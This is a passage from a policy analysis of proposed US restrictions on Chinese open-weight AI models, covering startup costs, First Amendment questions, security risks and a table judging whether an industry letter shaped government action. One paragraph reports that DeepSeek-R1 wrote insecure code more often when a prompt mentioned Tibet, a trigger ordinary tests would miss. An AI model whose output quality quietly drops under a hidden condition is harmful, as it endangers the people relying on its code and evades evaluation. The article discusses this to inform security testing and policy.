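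A ban could harm startups considerably. Two days before the letter, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies sent their own letter opposing a ban, according to an essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In a survey of Y Combinator's founders, nearly half of those who answered used open-weight models in their products. That figure includes models from every country, so fewer than half would lose a model under a ban on only Chinese ones, and some of those could now switch to Ergo.

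A ban would also raise a free speech question. Around 2000, federal appeals courts treated encryption source code as speech protected by the First Amendment. The argument is weaker for model weights, because people cannot read them as they can source code. However, in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. A model on the Ohio firm's servers sends no data to China, so that reasoning would not easily support a ban on private copies.

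In his Atlantic Council essay, JP Schnapper-Casteras says the government should police conduct instead of code. He suggests prosecuting credential fraud and trade-secret theft, limiting access to chips, and declining to buy particular products for the government. He is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so he may gain from cheap models. Still, the administration's later DeepSeek order and chip rule closely match his suggestions.

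### The case for limits

The House chairmen are mainly concerned about hidden dependence. They write in the report on the House Homeland Security Committee's site that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. China could not take back the weights Americans already have, but it could stop supplying better ones. Companies that had built everything around Kimi or Qwen would then have to switch as their models became outdated. This would be disruptive, though much less so than losing a model overnight, as Fable's customers did.

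The chairmen's comparison with Huawei is most useful for showing how long restrictions can take. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012. Commerce did not put the company on the Entity List until 2019, and removing the equipment from American networks took a separate law in 2020. The chairmen also cite DJI, the Chinese drone maker, whose products police departments and farmers had widely adopted before the government restricted new foreign-made drone models in December 2025.

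If Chinese models turn out to be dangerous, restricting them early would cost less than restricting them late, but if they do not, American companies will have paid more without any benefit. The precedent is therefore a stronger reason to find out now where the models are than to ban them everywhere. A bill of materials would show where they are, and it would also help a company that had to replace an American model.

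The security case depends on how a company uses the model. Most of the risks that DHS cites in its order concern DeepSeek's own app and servers, where Chinese authorities could obtain what users type. These risks disappear when an American company runs the weights itself. Moolenaar told Reuters that other risks remain, and DHS warns that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

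In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 produced code with severe flaws about 19% of the time. When the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an unintended result of training, not sabotage. The flaws matter more than their cause to a company whose customers depend on the code. An ordinary test would miss the increase unless its prompts mentioned Tibet.

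Limiting Chinese models in power stations or military contracts is easier to justify than a general ban. There are fewer users, inspectors can check what they run, and a hidden fault could do far more damage there than in a tool that sorts customer emails. But a rule based only on a developer's nationality would not address faults in American models, so these users would also need to test any model that replaced Kimi or Qwen.

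### What the letter changed

The signatories asked the government not to restrict open models prematurely, and four months later it had imposed no restrictions on private use. The order of events shows that this outcome alone is weak evidence that the letter influenced the government.

| Date | Event | Could the letter have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Officials stop four plans against Chinese models | No |
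| Mid-July 2026 | K3's launch revives efforts to restrict Chinese models | No |
| Week of 20 July | The administration backs open weights and threatens sanctions over distillation | Unlikely, since the letter came out only at the end of the week |
| 24 July | DHS dates its order against DeepSeek | No |
| August | The White House leaves open models out of its testing framework | Possibly |
| September | Three agencies issue an advisory about distillation | Unlikely |
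| Mid-November | Commerce limits remote use of chips | Unlikely |
| Mid-November | Officials discuss disclosure as an alternative to new restrictions | Possibly |
| 20 November | House chairmen recommend limits on some uses | No, since they want more restrictions |

In 2025, officials who opposed regulation stopped all four plans without any such letter. The same could have happened in 2026, but it was less certain. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had opposed restrictions, had since left, and Axios reported that officials more worried about national security had gained influence.

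Other influences could explain the testing framework at least as well as the letter does. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a few closed developers dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition. David Sacks had been making that argument to the White House before the letter appeared. The startups' letter also came out two days earlier and dealt more directly with Chinese models.

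The best evidence that industry pressure mattered is a Reuters report in which three people said the disclosure plan was meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Officials evidently expected companies to object, and a letter with more than 270 signatures would have given them good reason to expect this. But none of the three people mentioned the letter in the report, and officials might have avoided new restrictions solely to prevent a quarrel with Beijing. Stronger evidence would be a draft restriction that officials abandoned after the signatories objected, or an official's account of changing course because of the letter.

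The letter had a clearer effect on the public argument. It put OpenAI and Google on record against premature restrictions, which will make it awkward for either company to support a restriction openly. It also increased the pressure on Anthropic, which published a detailed position within three days and rejected a ban. Neither effect proves that the companies changed what they tell officials in private.

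On 2 December, Dille reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that includes Microsoft and is allied with the signatories, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. The disclosure plan and the House chairmen's recommendations were then only weeks old.
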